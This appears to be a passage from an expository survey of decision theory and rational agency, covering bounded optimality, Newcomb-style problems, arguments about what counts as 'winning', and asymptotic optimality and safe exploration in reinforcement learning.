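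Christiano soon found a problem that his criterion does not handle. Suppose Omega simulates an updateless agent that has been told that a causal agent takes both boxes, and fills the opaque box if the simulated agent still takes only that one. The real updateless agent is told the same thing and takes one box, because it expects the simulation to match its choice. It gets $1,000,000 and the causal agent gets $1,001,000. The updateless agent still gets less after being told about its rival, because the simulated agent has the same information.

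Fallenstein's stronger theorem avoids this problem by also requiring a proof of what the rival gets. If the updateless agent could prove that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000, it would take both. The simulated agent would do the same, so the opaque box would be empty and the proven claim would be false. No true axiom can therefore give the agent that proof, so the theorem does not apply.

*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines a measure of how much help an agent needs. The work-bounded complexity of a task is the length of the shortest extra input that would let an agent, starting from what it already has, reach a required performance within a given amount of computation. In the ten-box problem, a few bits identifying the right box are enough. The paper also notes that an environment with a short description may take a great deal of computation to predict. AIXI's ideal policy does not account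 for this computation.

### The best program for a given machine

The economist Herbert Simon argued that real decision makers cannot examine every option and so look for one that is good enough. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) applies his idea to AI agents and suggests judging a decision by the information, time and resources available when the agent made it. AI researchers began developing a more exact standard of this kind, bounded optimality, in the mid-1980s, and Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) gave it a detailed formal treatment.

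They start from the observation that the best action is often impossible to compute in time. A chess program that searches the whole game will find the right move, but it may take 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose on the clock. So they compare programs instead of actions. For a machine M, a bounded-optimal program is

l* = argmax V(l, M),

where the maximum runs over every program l that M can run. The value of a program is

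V(l, M) = Σ p(E) · V(l, M, E),

where the sum runs over the environments E, p(E) is the probability of E, and V(l, M, E) is the utility of everything that happens when M runs the program in E. Any time the program spends thinking affects its score, because the environment keeps changing in the meantime.

A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one of them must have the highest expected score in chess tournaments. The impossibility result does not rule out this kind of optimality, because the designer fixes the environments before choosing the program. The best program still has an evil problem, and a different program might have been best if that problem had been included among the environments with enough weight.

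The definition contains a prior, p(E), and the choice of program can depend on it. Russell and Subramanian consider a mail-sorting machine that must route each letter before the next one arrives. In one of their calculations, the machine has three rules, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. When time runs out, the machine follows the best rule it has finished running. Suppose the next letter arrives after either 3 or 8 seconds:

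| Program | Quality with 3 seconds | Quality with 8 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Run only the 7-second rule | 0 | 0.7 |
| Run the 2-second rule, then the 5-second rule | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Neither program dominates the other. The first has the higher average if the longer gap is more likely, and the second does if the shorter gap is more likely. Counting computation rules out programs that no machine could run in time, but the designer still has to choose among the rest the way Wald's statistician does.

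Russell and Subramanian partly remove the dependence on deadlines by weakening the standard. A program is asymptotically bounded-optimal if, once the problems are hard enough, it does at least as well on a machine faster by some constant factor as any other program does on the original machine. They construct universal programs that meet this standard whatever the deadlines are.

Doubling the running time shows how this is possible. Suppose a program spends 1 second on a calculation, then starts again and spends 2 seconds, then 4, then 8. From the end of the first second onwards, the longest completed run always took more than a quarter of the elapsed time. If longer runs never give worse answers, the program therefore does at least as well on a machine four times as fast as a program that knew the deadline in advance. The designer no longer needs probabilities for the deadlines, but still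 needs them for other differences between environments.

A bounded-optimal program can also make choices that look wrong when considered individually. For an agent without limits, the best plan remains the best from every point it reaches (Bellman's principle). *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) shows that this can fail when the comparison is limited to a restricted class of agents. Suppose a program is too small to tell two rooms apart and must turn the same way in both. Turning left earns 10 points in the first room and none in the second, while turning right earns none in the first and 4 in the second. The best program always turns left, even in the second room, where turning right would earn more. A version of the principle still holds if the class is closed under splicing, which roughly means that the class also contains any agent that follows one member up to some point and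 another afterwards.

Searching every program for the best one is hopeless in practice, but finding a better one can be manageable. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves negative results about programs that try to improve themselves, but those results rely on programs that may run forever. It then limits how long each program may run and how many replacements the search may consider. Under these limits, there is a search that always finishes and returns a replacement only if it scores higher than the original. The guarantee covers only what the score measures within the time limit.

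### Agents that test promises

Bounded optimality leaves the designer the hard task of finding the program before the agent meets any problem. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) instead have the agent learn to choose well over an endless series of decisions.

Suppose one option pays 0 or 1, depending on a very remote binary digit of π, and another pays a certain 0.6. An agent that knew all of mathematics would know the digit and choose accordingly, but a real agent has no way to calculate it and should take the 0.6 if it can do no better than guess. Oesterheld and colleagues ask the agent to learn this, and do not expect any theory to tell it on its first attempt.

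In each round, the agent chooses an option and estimates its reward. It also has a list of hypotheses, each of which specifies an option and predicts its reward. The theory imposes two conditions. First, the agent must not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent estimates, the agent must keep testing it by choosing the options it specifies. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the predictions by a total that grows without limit.

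In the π example, suppose each round offers a new remote digit and a new certain payment x. One hypothesis recommends the payment and promises x. The payment always equals x, so the agent must eventually estimate at least x. Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises slightly less than one half. If the agent cannot predict the digits, the digit pays more than promised on average, so the agent must also eventually estimate at least about one half. Since the agent may not overestimate, it has to earn the larger of x and one half on average. To do so, it must take the digit when x is below one half and the payment when x is above, in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

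Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction among the hypotheses in every round. The highest bidder determines the choice, pays its bid and receives the reward. A hypothesis that keeps receiving less than it bid runs out of money and can no longer bid high. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance, for example 1/(n·i²) in round n for the i-th hypothesis on the list. The allowances shrink, but each hypothesis's total grows without limit, so none is permanently excluded. The order of the list acts somewhat like a prior, because hypotheses near the top get more chances early on.

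If the hypotheses are all those that a computer can run within some time limit, the agent needs slightly more time than that to meet the two conditions. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, apart from trivial cases, no agent can meet them within the limit. This fits Christiano's point that an agent should not have to match rivals that compute for longer than it does.

The theory treats evil problems differently than the other standards do. Suppose one option always pays 1/2, and the other pays 1 if the agent's own program chooses the first option in that round, and 0 otherwise. A rival that takes the second option gets 1 whenever the agent takes the first, but the agent gets 0 whenever it takes the second option itself. A hypothesis that recommends the second option and promises 1 therefore fails every test, and the agent learns to take the first option almost always. The agent has made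 no mistake by this standard, which counts only the reward the agent itself gets by following a recommendation. In Newcomb's problem, the same reasoning leads the agent to take one box.

These guarantees hold only in the long run, and they may not determine the result when two such agents meet. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two such agents playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can settle arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each player more than it could guarantee alone. So two agents that both satisfy the theory may cooperate almost every time or defect almost every time.

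## The view that performance alone cannot choose a decision theory

The standard set by Oesterheld and colleagues leaves much of an agent's behaviour open. In *Winning isn't enough*, Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) argue that other standards of performance have similar problems. People who work on AI safety often suggest adopting whichever decision theory "wins". Clifton and DiGiovanni reply that any precise meaning of "winning" either permits too much or depends on an assumption that performance cannot justify.

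### Four meanings of "winning"

Winning might mean never following a strategy that the agent could have known to be worse than another. Clifton and DiGiovanni accept this as a requirement but think it excludes very little. Dutch book arguments and complete class theorems show at most that an agent should behave as if it were maximising expected utility under some prior. They don't determine which prior, and the agent needn't use one to make its decisions.

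For example, an agent with a credal set can follow Dynamic Strong Maximality, which roughly forbids a plan only if some other plan is better under every distribution in the set. In the earlier choice between a sure 4 and a bet on red worth between 3 and 6, the rule permits both options, so the agent needs a further principle to choose between them. Maximin picks the sure 4. Minimax regret picks the bet, because the bet can fall at most 1 short of the sure 4, while the sure 4 can fall 2 short of the bet. The requirement to avoid dominated strategies gives no reason to prefer either principle.

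A reader of the essay suggested that comparing whole plans might exclude more than this. Suppose an adviser has no idea whether a charity does good or harm, but is about to read a report containing either good or bad news about it. The adviser could recommend giving $1,000 more after good news and $1,000 less after bad news. If each is equally likely, this plan leaves the expected donation unchanged and moves money to the cases where the charity looks better, so it seems better than saying nothing. But the chance of good news may be vague too. If it lies anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, the plan could change the expected donation by anything from −$200 to +$200, and the adviser, who doesn't know whether donations do good, cannot say whether that change is an improvement.

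A second meaning of winning is doing well in the long run, as bandit algorithms do when their average regret shrinks to zero. Guarantees of this kind assume the agent can see how well it did and try again after a mistake. Clifton and DiGiovanni point out that neither assumption holds for the decisions they care about most. Nobody has observed whether a given way of handling advanced AI prevents a catastrophe, and a catastrophe might be permanent.

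Past success is a reason to trust a method only if whatever produced the success is still at work. Gut feeling, for example, may be a good guide to people's characters and a poor one to share prices, and we know this because we have some idea of how each judgement works. Using past success to justify that idea as well would be circular. Clifton and DiGiovanni cite Yudkowsky's example of a rule that Occam's razor works until 8 October 2007 and then stops. On that date, the rule fits all the evidence as well as ordinary Occam's razor does, and only a preference for simplicity counts against it.

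Finally, people sometimes reject a theory because its advice seems obviously wrong. Clifton and DiGiovanni quote a writer who rejects an argument because it implies that a kind person might as well support a "For Malaria Foundation" as the Against Malaria Foundation. They reply that someone who judges acts by their consequences needs a reason to think the rejected advice has worse consequences. Rejecting the advice only because it seems wrong abandons that way of judging.

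Clifton and DiGiovanni conclude that people must also rely on principles they find compelling in their own right, such as Occam's razor or giving equal probability to possibilities they have no reason to distinguish. Someone who accepts precise probabilities and Occam's razor can then define winning as maximising expected utility under a simplicity prior updated on the evidence. Performance ranks procedures by that definition, but only after the principles have supplied the prior. Clifton and DiGiovanni prefer to suspend judgement where no principle settles the matter, which often leaves them with no view about how their actions affect the distant future.

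Another reader objected that nobody on the forum where the essay appeared, or in academic decision theory, treats avoiding dominated strategies as a complete guide. The reply was that the essay claimed only that people often argue for norms of rationality this way, which is true, though citations would have helped. The objection is right about defenders of the complete class theorem such as Demski, who agrees that choosing a prior takes further considerations. It does not affect the argument about the other three meanings.

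### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Philosophers have long argued about winning, mostly over Newcomb's problem. One-boxers, who take only the opaque box, usually end up much richer than two-boxers, who take both. One-boxers therefore ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?"

In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), the philosopher David Lewis defended two-boxers by replying that "the riches were reserved for the irrational". By the time they chose, their opaque boxes were empty, so they never had the option of taking a million. Lewis still thought the dispute was a standoff, because he could not make one-boxers accept that a predictor can make irrational people rich.

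To do that, he needed a predictor that fills the opaque box only for people it expects to make the choice that is irrational under evidential decision theory. If that choice is taking one box, one-boxers find the million, which makes taking one box evidentially rational. If it is taking both, two-boxers get $1,001,000, which makes taking both rational. If the theory ranks the two choices equally, the predictor never fills the box, so taking both is $1,000 better and the choices are not equal after all. Because no such problem is possible, it is consistent for one-boxers to treat foreseeable riches as a sign of rationality and for two-boxers to refuse to.

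Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), defends two-boxing with a variant in which an observer fills the opaque box for people with blue eyes. Blue-eyed people tend to take one box, and everyone else tends to take both. The one-boxers get rich because of their eyes, and each of them leaves $1,000 behind. Wells thinks Newcomb's problem is similar. If the predictor relies on a brain scan, one-boxers get rich because they have the kind of brain that the predictor rewards.

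Unlike eye colour, which has nothing to do with how a person decides, the feature in the scan may be what makes someone take one box. A causal theorist thinks this difference doesn't matter, because the agent can't change either feature when choosing.

Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, attacks the claim that two-boxers had no opportunity to get the million. In a Frankfurt case, someone acts by choice, but a hidden device would have forced the same act if the person had been about to choose differently. Philosophers who use these cases typically say that the person had no opportunity to do otherwise. Ahmed argues that anyone who agrees with them cannot also defend two-boxers by saying that they had no opportunity to get the million.

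Wells thinks that wealth is sometimes relevant. Suppose a fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. An agent may take the box free or pay $3,000 for it. Taking it free gains $1,000 on average and paying loses $2,000. Everyone has the same chance of getting the cheque, so here the richer agents are richer because they choose better.

He then adds a predictor and a light to turn the argument against evidential decision theory. After the coin toss, the predictor forecasts whether the agent will pay for the box. The light is on if the box contains the cheque and the forecast is "free", and off if it contains the invoice and the forecast is "pay". In the other two cases, a second coin toss determines whether the light is on. The agent may look at the light at no charge or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

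If the predictor is perfect, an evidential agent that looks will expect these average results:

| Light | Pay $3,000 for the box | Take the box free |
|---|---|---|
| On | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

When the light is on, for instance, an agent that pays can be sure of the cheque, because the light is never on when the forecast is "pay" and the box contains the invoice. The evidential agent would therefore pay for the box whatever it saw, and would lose $2,000 on average. It foresees this, so it pays the fee instead, takes the box for free and loses $1,000 on average. A causal agent looks at the light, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average. Both agents have the same chance of getting the cheque.

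In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, Ahmed denies that Wells has described a problem in which evidential agents end up poorer. He identifies four problems that Wells's example could describe and argues that evidential agents do at least as well as causal ones in each.

The causal theorist in Gallow's dialogue *Riches and Rationality* concludes that the sign of rationality is how much wealth an agent creates in the long run, not how much it has. A one-boxer who finds a million did not create it by choosing one box, so this measure leaves it out. The measure makes the causal view clearer, but a one-boxer has no reason to adopt a measure that excludes the million.

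### Testing theories instead of acts

In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) tries to give the one-boxers' question a firmer basis. He compares a decision theorist to a pharmaceutical scientist, who changes the treatment, holds everything else fixed and measures the result. In Newcomb's problem, the experimenter can change either the act or the decision theory.

In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more if the experiment changes only the agent's act, after the prediction is made. If the experiment instead changes the agent's theory before the prediction, agents whose theory recommends taking one box usually get the million. Both results are about cause and effect, so someone who cares only about causes could accept either experiment as the test of rationality.

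Greene prefers to test theories by how well their followers do, because he finds it odd that being rational should leave an agent worse off. He denies that the predictor rewards irrationality, since it rewards anyone it expects to take one box, whatever their reasons. He also thinks evidential decision theory fails the test. When both boxes are transparent, an evidential agent that can see the contents takes both, so an accurate predictor leaves it without the million. A theory that recommends taking one box even then would make its followers richer.

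His method also handles the smoking lesion problem. Neither smoking nor following a theory that recommends it affects whether a person has the lesion, so both experiments favour smoking.

In Greene's view, a fair experiment gives agents accurate beliefs and unlimited time to think, and never makes the reward depend on which theory they follow. A demon that kills causal theorists is no evidence against causal decision theory, just as poisoning every patient who takes a flu treatment would not show that the treatment is ineffective. Greene suspects that no theory is best in every fair experiment. He would prefer theories with the best average results, but the average depends on which problems the experimenter includes and how much weight each one gets. His approach supports Clifton and DiGiovanni's point, because someone has to decide what to vary and how to weight the results before anyone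 can rank the theories by their success.

The starting time can also matter. If the predictor made its forecast before the agent was born, nothing the agent does, including adopting a theory, can affect the forecast. An experiment could still vary whatever produces the agent, but Greene regards that as a different study, which does not measure the agent's own rationality. That study may be more useful to someone who designs agents.

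### When two agents face the same problem

Both sides in this dispute assume some account of when two agents face the same problem. Skalse distinguishes three such accounts. Two situations are physically equivalent if the same acts have the same consequences in both, experientially equivalent if the agents observe the same things before choosing, and epistemically equivalent if the agents give every proposition the same probability. He draws these distinctions while discussing replies to his counterexample, in which the opaque box is full only if one particular theory forbids taking it, whichever theory the agent follows.

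The table applies these accounts to two agents that choose differently. In it, the contents of the boxes are part of the physical situation, as the reply about unequal opportunities requires.

| Account | Newcomb's problem | Skalse's problem |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Different | Same |
| Experiential | Same | Same |
| Epistemic | Different if the agents can predict their own choices | Different if the agents know their own theories |

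A causal theorist who says that one-boxers had better options is using the physical account. On that account, the millions that one-boxers win in Newcomb's problem are not evidence against causal decision theory. The theorist cannot give the same reply in Skalse's problem, where the boxes are the same for everyone.

One-boxers who defend their choice by pointing to the millions they win can rely on the experiential account of a fair contest, since one-boxers and two-boxers see the same boxes and hear the same rules. But Skalse's problem is also fair by that account, and the one-boxers' own theory loses in one version of it.

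Under the epistemic account, Skalse's problem does not count against any theory. An agent that knows which theory it follows can work out what it will do, so its beliefs differ from those of a rival that follows another theory. But the same is true of a one-boxer and a two-boxer who can each predict their own choice. Anyone who uses this account to excuse a loss therefore cannot consistently cite Newcomb's problem as a win, at least for agents that know themselves this well.

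One could also say that both agents in Skalse's problem choose correctly, even though they face the same problem and one gets less than the other. The rational act would then depend on which decision theory an agent already follows. Skalse does not see how to make this precise, and suspects it amounts to saying that the agents face different problems.

### The rational act and the right agent to build

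Some of the disagreement disappears once people separate the questions of which act is rational and which agent to build. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill complains that Yudkowsky and Soares move between these questions when they say that their theory gets the most utility. He illustrates the difference with the Bomb problem.

An agent must take one of two open boxes. The right box is empty and costs $100. The left box is free, but it contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there because she expected the agent to take the right box. If she had expected the agent to take the left box, she would have put nothing in it. She is wrong only once in a trillion trillion times. Functional decision theory tells the agent to take the left box, because an agent whose decision function returns "left" would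 almost certainly have found no bomb there.

MacAskill considers this advice absurd, since the agent can see the bomb and could avoid it for $100. But the comparison is different for someone building an agent before the predictor examines it. An agent that always takes the left box saves $100 except in the one case in a trillion trillion when the predictor is wrong. That agent does better on average unless its death is worse than losing 100 trillion trillion dollars.

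He compares the two questions to two kinds of rule in chess. Checkmate determines who has won, but a player who wants to win follows other rules, such as not bringing the queen out too early. Similarly, a causal theorist can believe that taking both boxes is rational and still build an agent that takes only one, as long as the predictor hasn't yet made its prediction.

The forum post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests using "decision theory" for the study of which choices are rational, and "commitment theory" for the study of which choices it would have been good to bind oneself to earlier. If a blackmailer threatens only people she expects to pay, everyone can agree that it is worthwhile to commit in advance to refusing, without agreeing that refusing is rational once the threat has arrived. Another post, *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*,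 says that decision theories concern only wise decisions and not how to program an AI. A commenter replied that this wins the argument by definition.

New names would not settle every question about design, because building an agent is also an act. Suppose a predictor has already forecast which agent a company will build, and has filled the opaque box only if it expected an agent that takes just that box. A causal designer reasons that she can no longer affect the contents, so she builds an agent that takes both boxes. An evidential designer builds one that takes only the opaque box, because doing so is good evidence that the box is full. They disagree for the same reason that causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about which boxes a person should take.

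### What a different agent would have got

To say that an agent chose badly, one has to say what would have happened if it had chosen differently. *Third-person counterfactuals*, a post on the theory of updateless agents, distinguishes two kinds of counterfactual. An agent uses a first-person counterfactual when it is deciding and asks what will happen if it takes a certain action. A third-person counterfactual is used by someone judging the agent, who asks what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

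The judge's question also has two versions. In the physical version, the judge replaces the agent with another and sees what the new one gets. Fallenstein's optimality theorems for the updateless agent use this version. In the logical version, the judge asks what would have happened if the same agent's reasoning had led to another action. According to the post, the physical version is easier to analyse, but the logical one seems closer to what people care about.

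The post defines the logical version in terms of proofs. An action leads to an outcome when the logic proves that the agent gets the outcome if it takes the action, and does not prove that the agent won't take it. The second condition is necessary because anything follows from a false statement. If an agent provably always takes action 3, the logic can prove both that action 1 would bring it a fortune and that action 1 would ruin it, so the definition assigns no outcome to action 1. It also assigns no outcome when the logic cannot connect an action to a single one.

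If the definition gives an answer for every action, the updateless agent always takes the action that leads to the best outcome. The post calls this result rather trivial, because the agent searches for the same proofs that the judge uses.

The two versions can lead to opposite verdicts. In one of Fallenstein's problems described earlier, the updateless agent takes action 2, which pays $5, because it can prove that action 1 would pay nothing. Under the logical version, action 1 does lead to nothing, so the agent did as well as it could. Under the physical version, it got $5 less than it could have, because a rule that always takes action 1 gets $10. So people who agree on every payoff can disagree about whether this agent performed well.

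### Losing money voluntarily

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, propose a narrower test. They accept that no theory can get the most money in every problem, and ask only that an agent not give money away when it could decline to take part and lose nothing.

A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The day before, the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she expected the buyer not to choose. Both believe her predictions are right 75 per cent of the time. Whichever box the buyer takes has a 25 per cent chance of containing money, so buying loses $0.25 on average (0.25 × $3 − $1), and an evidential agent buys nothing.

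A causal agent buys a box because it treats the contents as settled and judges how likely each box is to be full independently of its current choice. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be its probabilities that the seller predicted no purchase, a purchase of box 1 and a purchase of box 2. Box 1 is full with probability p₀ + p₂, and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one box is at least 50 per cent likely to be full. The agent therefore expects to gain at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 by buying that box. After paying, it believes, as the seller does, that the box is probably empty.

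A causal theorist could object that the $0.25 is an expected loss calculated in the evidential way, which is what is in dispute. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add a step that makes the loss certain. On Monday, after making her prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The agent can refuse both offers and lose nothing. But on Monday, a causal agent treats its own choice on Tuesday like any other future event. It expects to buy a box and lose $0.25 on average, so it pays the $0.20.

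The first defence they consider is that nobody could predict a causal agent well enough, but the seller needs only a small advantage over chance. If she is right 55 per cent of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The causal agent then expects to gain at least $0.05 but loses about $0.05 on average. People are often this predictable, and a seller who has the source code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly.

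Tossing a coin that the seller cannot predict would protect the buyer, but causal decision theory never strictly prefers to toss one. If box 1 always contains an extra cent, the buyer may not even be indifferent between the boxes. The seller could also empty both boxes if she sees the buyer toss a coin. Tossing a coin would then cause a loss, so a causal agent would avoid it.

A second defence is that causal decision theory was never meant for such cases. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show the theory's merits, and that people will still want a theory for predictable agents such as computer programs.

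A causal theorist might also accept the loss, since causal decision theory already gives different advice before and after the prediction in Newcomb's problem. But that prediction ends the agent's influence over the opaque box, and nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday.

The remaining defences change the theory. One has the agent follow on Tuesday the plan it would have committed to on Monday. The agent then refuses to pay the $0.20, but it still buys a box when there is no Monday offer. A more successful change gives the agent a set of probability distributions, called a credal set, and has it judge each option by its worst expected result across the set. The set can include one distribution under which box 1 is probably empty and another under which box 2 is, so the agent buys neither. This agent still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so passing the test does not require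 one-boxing. Oesterheld and Conitzer nevertheless consider the offer a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox causal decision theory.

Evidential decision theory can have similar trouble. If Wells's problem with the light is sound, an evidential agent pays $2,000 to avoid looking and then takes the box free. Whatever the box contains, the agent ends up $2,000 poorer than if it had looked and then taken the box free. In both problems, the agent pays to avoid a choice that it expects to make later. An agent that used evidential reasoning to choose a whole plan in advance, and then kept to it, would neither buy from the seller nor pay to avoid the light. But in MacAskill's problem, keeping to such a plan means taking the box with the bomb.

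## Whether learning can make the prior unimportant

A designer who averages over problems must choose a prior, while one who prefers guarantees gives up some expected reward to avoid choosing one. Learning might make the choice of prior less important. If an agent would in time correct any initial prior, its designer could pick one almost arbitrarily, and the agent would eventually act about as well as if it had known its environment from the start.

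### Doing well in the end

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, give this hope two exact forms. Let h be everything that has happened to the agent so far. Let V\*(h) be the most future reward that any policy could expect from that point in the true environment, and V^π(h) what the agent's own policy π can expect. Later rewards count for less, and the scale runs from 0 to 1. The agent's shortfall is

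V\*(h) − V^π(h).

An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if its shortfall shrinks to zero in every environment in the class, and weakly asymptotically optimal if its average shortfall over all steps so far does. The weak form allows serious mistakes forever, provided they become rare. For example, suppose one arm always gives a reward of 1 and another always gives 0, and the agent pulls the bad arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. If each step counts half as much as the one before, every bad pull brings a shortfall of at least one half, so the agent is not strongly asymptotically optimal. It is still weakly asymptotically optimal, because bad pulls become so rare (only 20 in the first million steps) that its average shortfall shrinks to zero.

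Lattimore and Hutter proved that no agent passes the strong test in all computable environments. To see why, suppose that each step counts nine tenths as much as the one before, and that an agent can go up, for a reward of one half, or down, for no reward. Going down three times in a row loses about 0.14 of value, so an agent that passes the test must eventually stop doing it. Now suppose the environment is changed so that, after the agent has stopped, the third consecutive move down and every further one give a reward of 1. The agent sees and does the same as before, so it never finds the new reward. It gets at most 0.5, while going down repeatedly would be worth 0.81.

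This proof requires knowing when the agent will stop exploring, so it covers only agents that don't randomise. An agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t explores less and less often, but never stops for good.

### Why a Bayesian agent stops exploring

AIXI fails even the weak test. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that every Bayesian agent with a fixed prior fails it in some computable environment. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example of how this happens.

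Action 0 always pays one half. Action 1 pays nothing before some unknown step i and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability one half to action 1 never paying, and probability 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each possible value of i. Each step again counts nine tenths as much as the one before. At the start, trying action 1 once is worth 0.5875 and never trying it is worth 0.5, so the agent explores.

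Suppose the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. It is now about 99 per cent sure that action 1 will never pay. Another try would be worth at most 0.455, so it takes action 0 for the rest of its life. If action 1 starts paying at step 1,000, the agent gets half of what it could have had from then on.

The agent stops because one more try isn't worth the reward it would give up. Its reasoning is sound, and its prior contains no threat of hell like the dogmatic prior's. Leike and Hutter attribute the problem to discounting. An agent that values early rewards most has to start collecting them before it has learned much, so the bias in its prior persists.

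The remedy is to make the agent explore more than it would based on its own calculations. BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore introduced in 2013, normally acts as a Bayesian agent would, but it also keeps calculating how much it could expect to learn by exploring (*AIXIjs*, 2017). When that amount passes a threshold, which falls towards zero over time, the agent spends a while seeking information instead of reward.

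In the example, trying action 1 again at step 101 would yield only about 0.001 bits of information on average. If the agent still hasn't tried it again by step 1,000, a try would yield about 0.07 bits, because the action could have started giving reward at some point in the last 900 steps. BayesExp therefore tries it again. It passes the weak test with any positive prior, as long as the prior has finite entropy (so there is only a limited amount to learn) and the distance the agent looks ahead grows much more slowly than its age.

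In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) present a later agent, Inq (for "inquisitive"), that passes the strong test. Inq considers exploratory expeditions of every length, and the more it expects to learn from one, the more likely it is to take the next step of it. It decides at every step whether to continue, because committing to long expeditions would keep lowering its expected reward. Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove that Inq's shortfall shrinks to zero with probability 1 in every computable environment, provided that it doesn't look further and further ahead over time. Kim and Lee's agent explores at random at a small constant rate, which brings its shortfall below any chosen level but not to zero.

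So by this measure an agent can overcome its prior, but the measure doesn't count what the agent loses while it learns.

### Two doors

Suppose an agent's first action is to choose one of two doors. One leads to a reward of 1 at every step forever, the other to a reward of 0 forever, and the agent can't tell beforehand which is which. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

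Over 1,000 steps, an agent that always picks the left door has a regret of 1,000 if the reward is on the right and 0 if it is on the left. Tossing a fair coin gives an expected regret of 500 wherever the reward is, and no procedure has a lower worst-case expected regret. An agent that averages under a prior will take the left door if the prior gives that door a 51 per cent chance of being the good one. If the agent is wrong, it finds out immediately but cannot reverse its choice.

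Yet the agent that picked the wrong door passes both tests of asymptotic optimality. No policy can earn any reward from there, so V\*(h) and V^π(h) are both 0, and the shortfall is 0. The tests compare the agent with the best any policy could do from the agent's current position, however it got there. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledged this when they proposed the definitions, and thought it unavoidable for learning in environments with traps.

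Regret is measured from the start, so it does count the loss. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), connects the two measures for recoverable environments. An environment is recoverable if an agent that follows the worst possible policy for a long time and then switches to the best can expect almost as much reward from then on as one that followed the best policy throughout. In such an environment, with suitable discounting, an agent whose expected shortfall shrinks to zero also has an average regret per step that shrinks to zero.

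Thompson sampling is one method that achieves this. The agent draws an environment at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then draws again.

Recoverability requires that the loss from returning after a mistake become negligible over time, as well as that returning be possible. If returning always takes ten steps, the loss becomes negligible only for an agent whose horizon keeps growing. For an agent with a fixed horizon, ten lost steps matter as much later as they did at the start. A dogmatic prior can therefore keep such a Bayesian agent following a bad policy even where every mistake is reversible.

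### The danger of trying everything

An agent that must pass the strong test everywhere cannot avoid traps by being careful. Cohen and colleagues (2020) proved that, in a world that never offers near-maximum reward forever, such an agent will, with probability 1, either cause any given event or lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or, in their word, "incapacitated".

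The proof uses a possible heaven much as the dogmatic prior uses a possible hell. Suppose an agent has pressed a red button ten times with bad results and decides never to press it again. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen but gives the maximum reward forever after the eleventh press. The agent has to do well in that environment too, so it must press again, and the same argument applies after every later press. If each press has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 presses is about 0.7 per cent.

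Destruction is certain unless the risk falls quickly enough. For agents that nobody resets after a failure, *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) gives the chance of avoiding irreversible states as the product of (1 − ε) over all steps, where ε is the risk at each step. The product goes to zero if the risk stays constant at any level above zero, or if it falls slowly, as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. If the risk instead fell as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the agent would have an even chance of surviving forever. An agent that must keep pressing the button can't reduce its risk that fast.

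The theorem gives no timescale for disaster, so an agent might do a great deal of useful work first. Being unable to destroy itself may also do an agent no harm, as Cohen and colleagues concede for a chess program. Designers can sometimes prevent self-destruction by keeping dangerous options out of an agent's reach. The result matters most for agents with wide access to the world, whose designers can't list every danger in advance.

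It also changes how AIXI's failure looks. One of the three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, accepting that he might miss something wonderful forever. By the standard of asymptotic optimality, that was a mistake. Leike and Hutter have a similar worry about BayesExp, which must sometimes take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent that stops exploring because the risk is too great seems more sensible, but which risks it judges too great then depends on its prior.

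### Exploring with outside help

Recent work on safe exploration is mostly about what else an agent needs, such as a mentor, in order to learn without ruining itself. Cohen and colleagues' own proposal, Mentee, lets a mentor choose its exploratory actions, and hands over control more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run it earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and the probability that it hands over control falls to zero. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proved a regret bound for an agent that can ask an adviser when there are finitely many possible environments, each with finitely many states.

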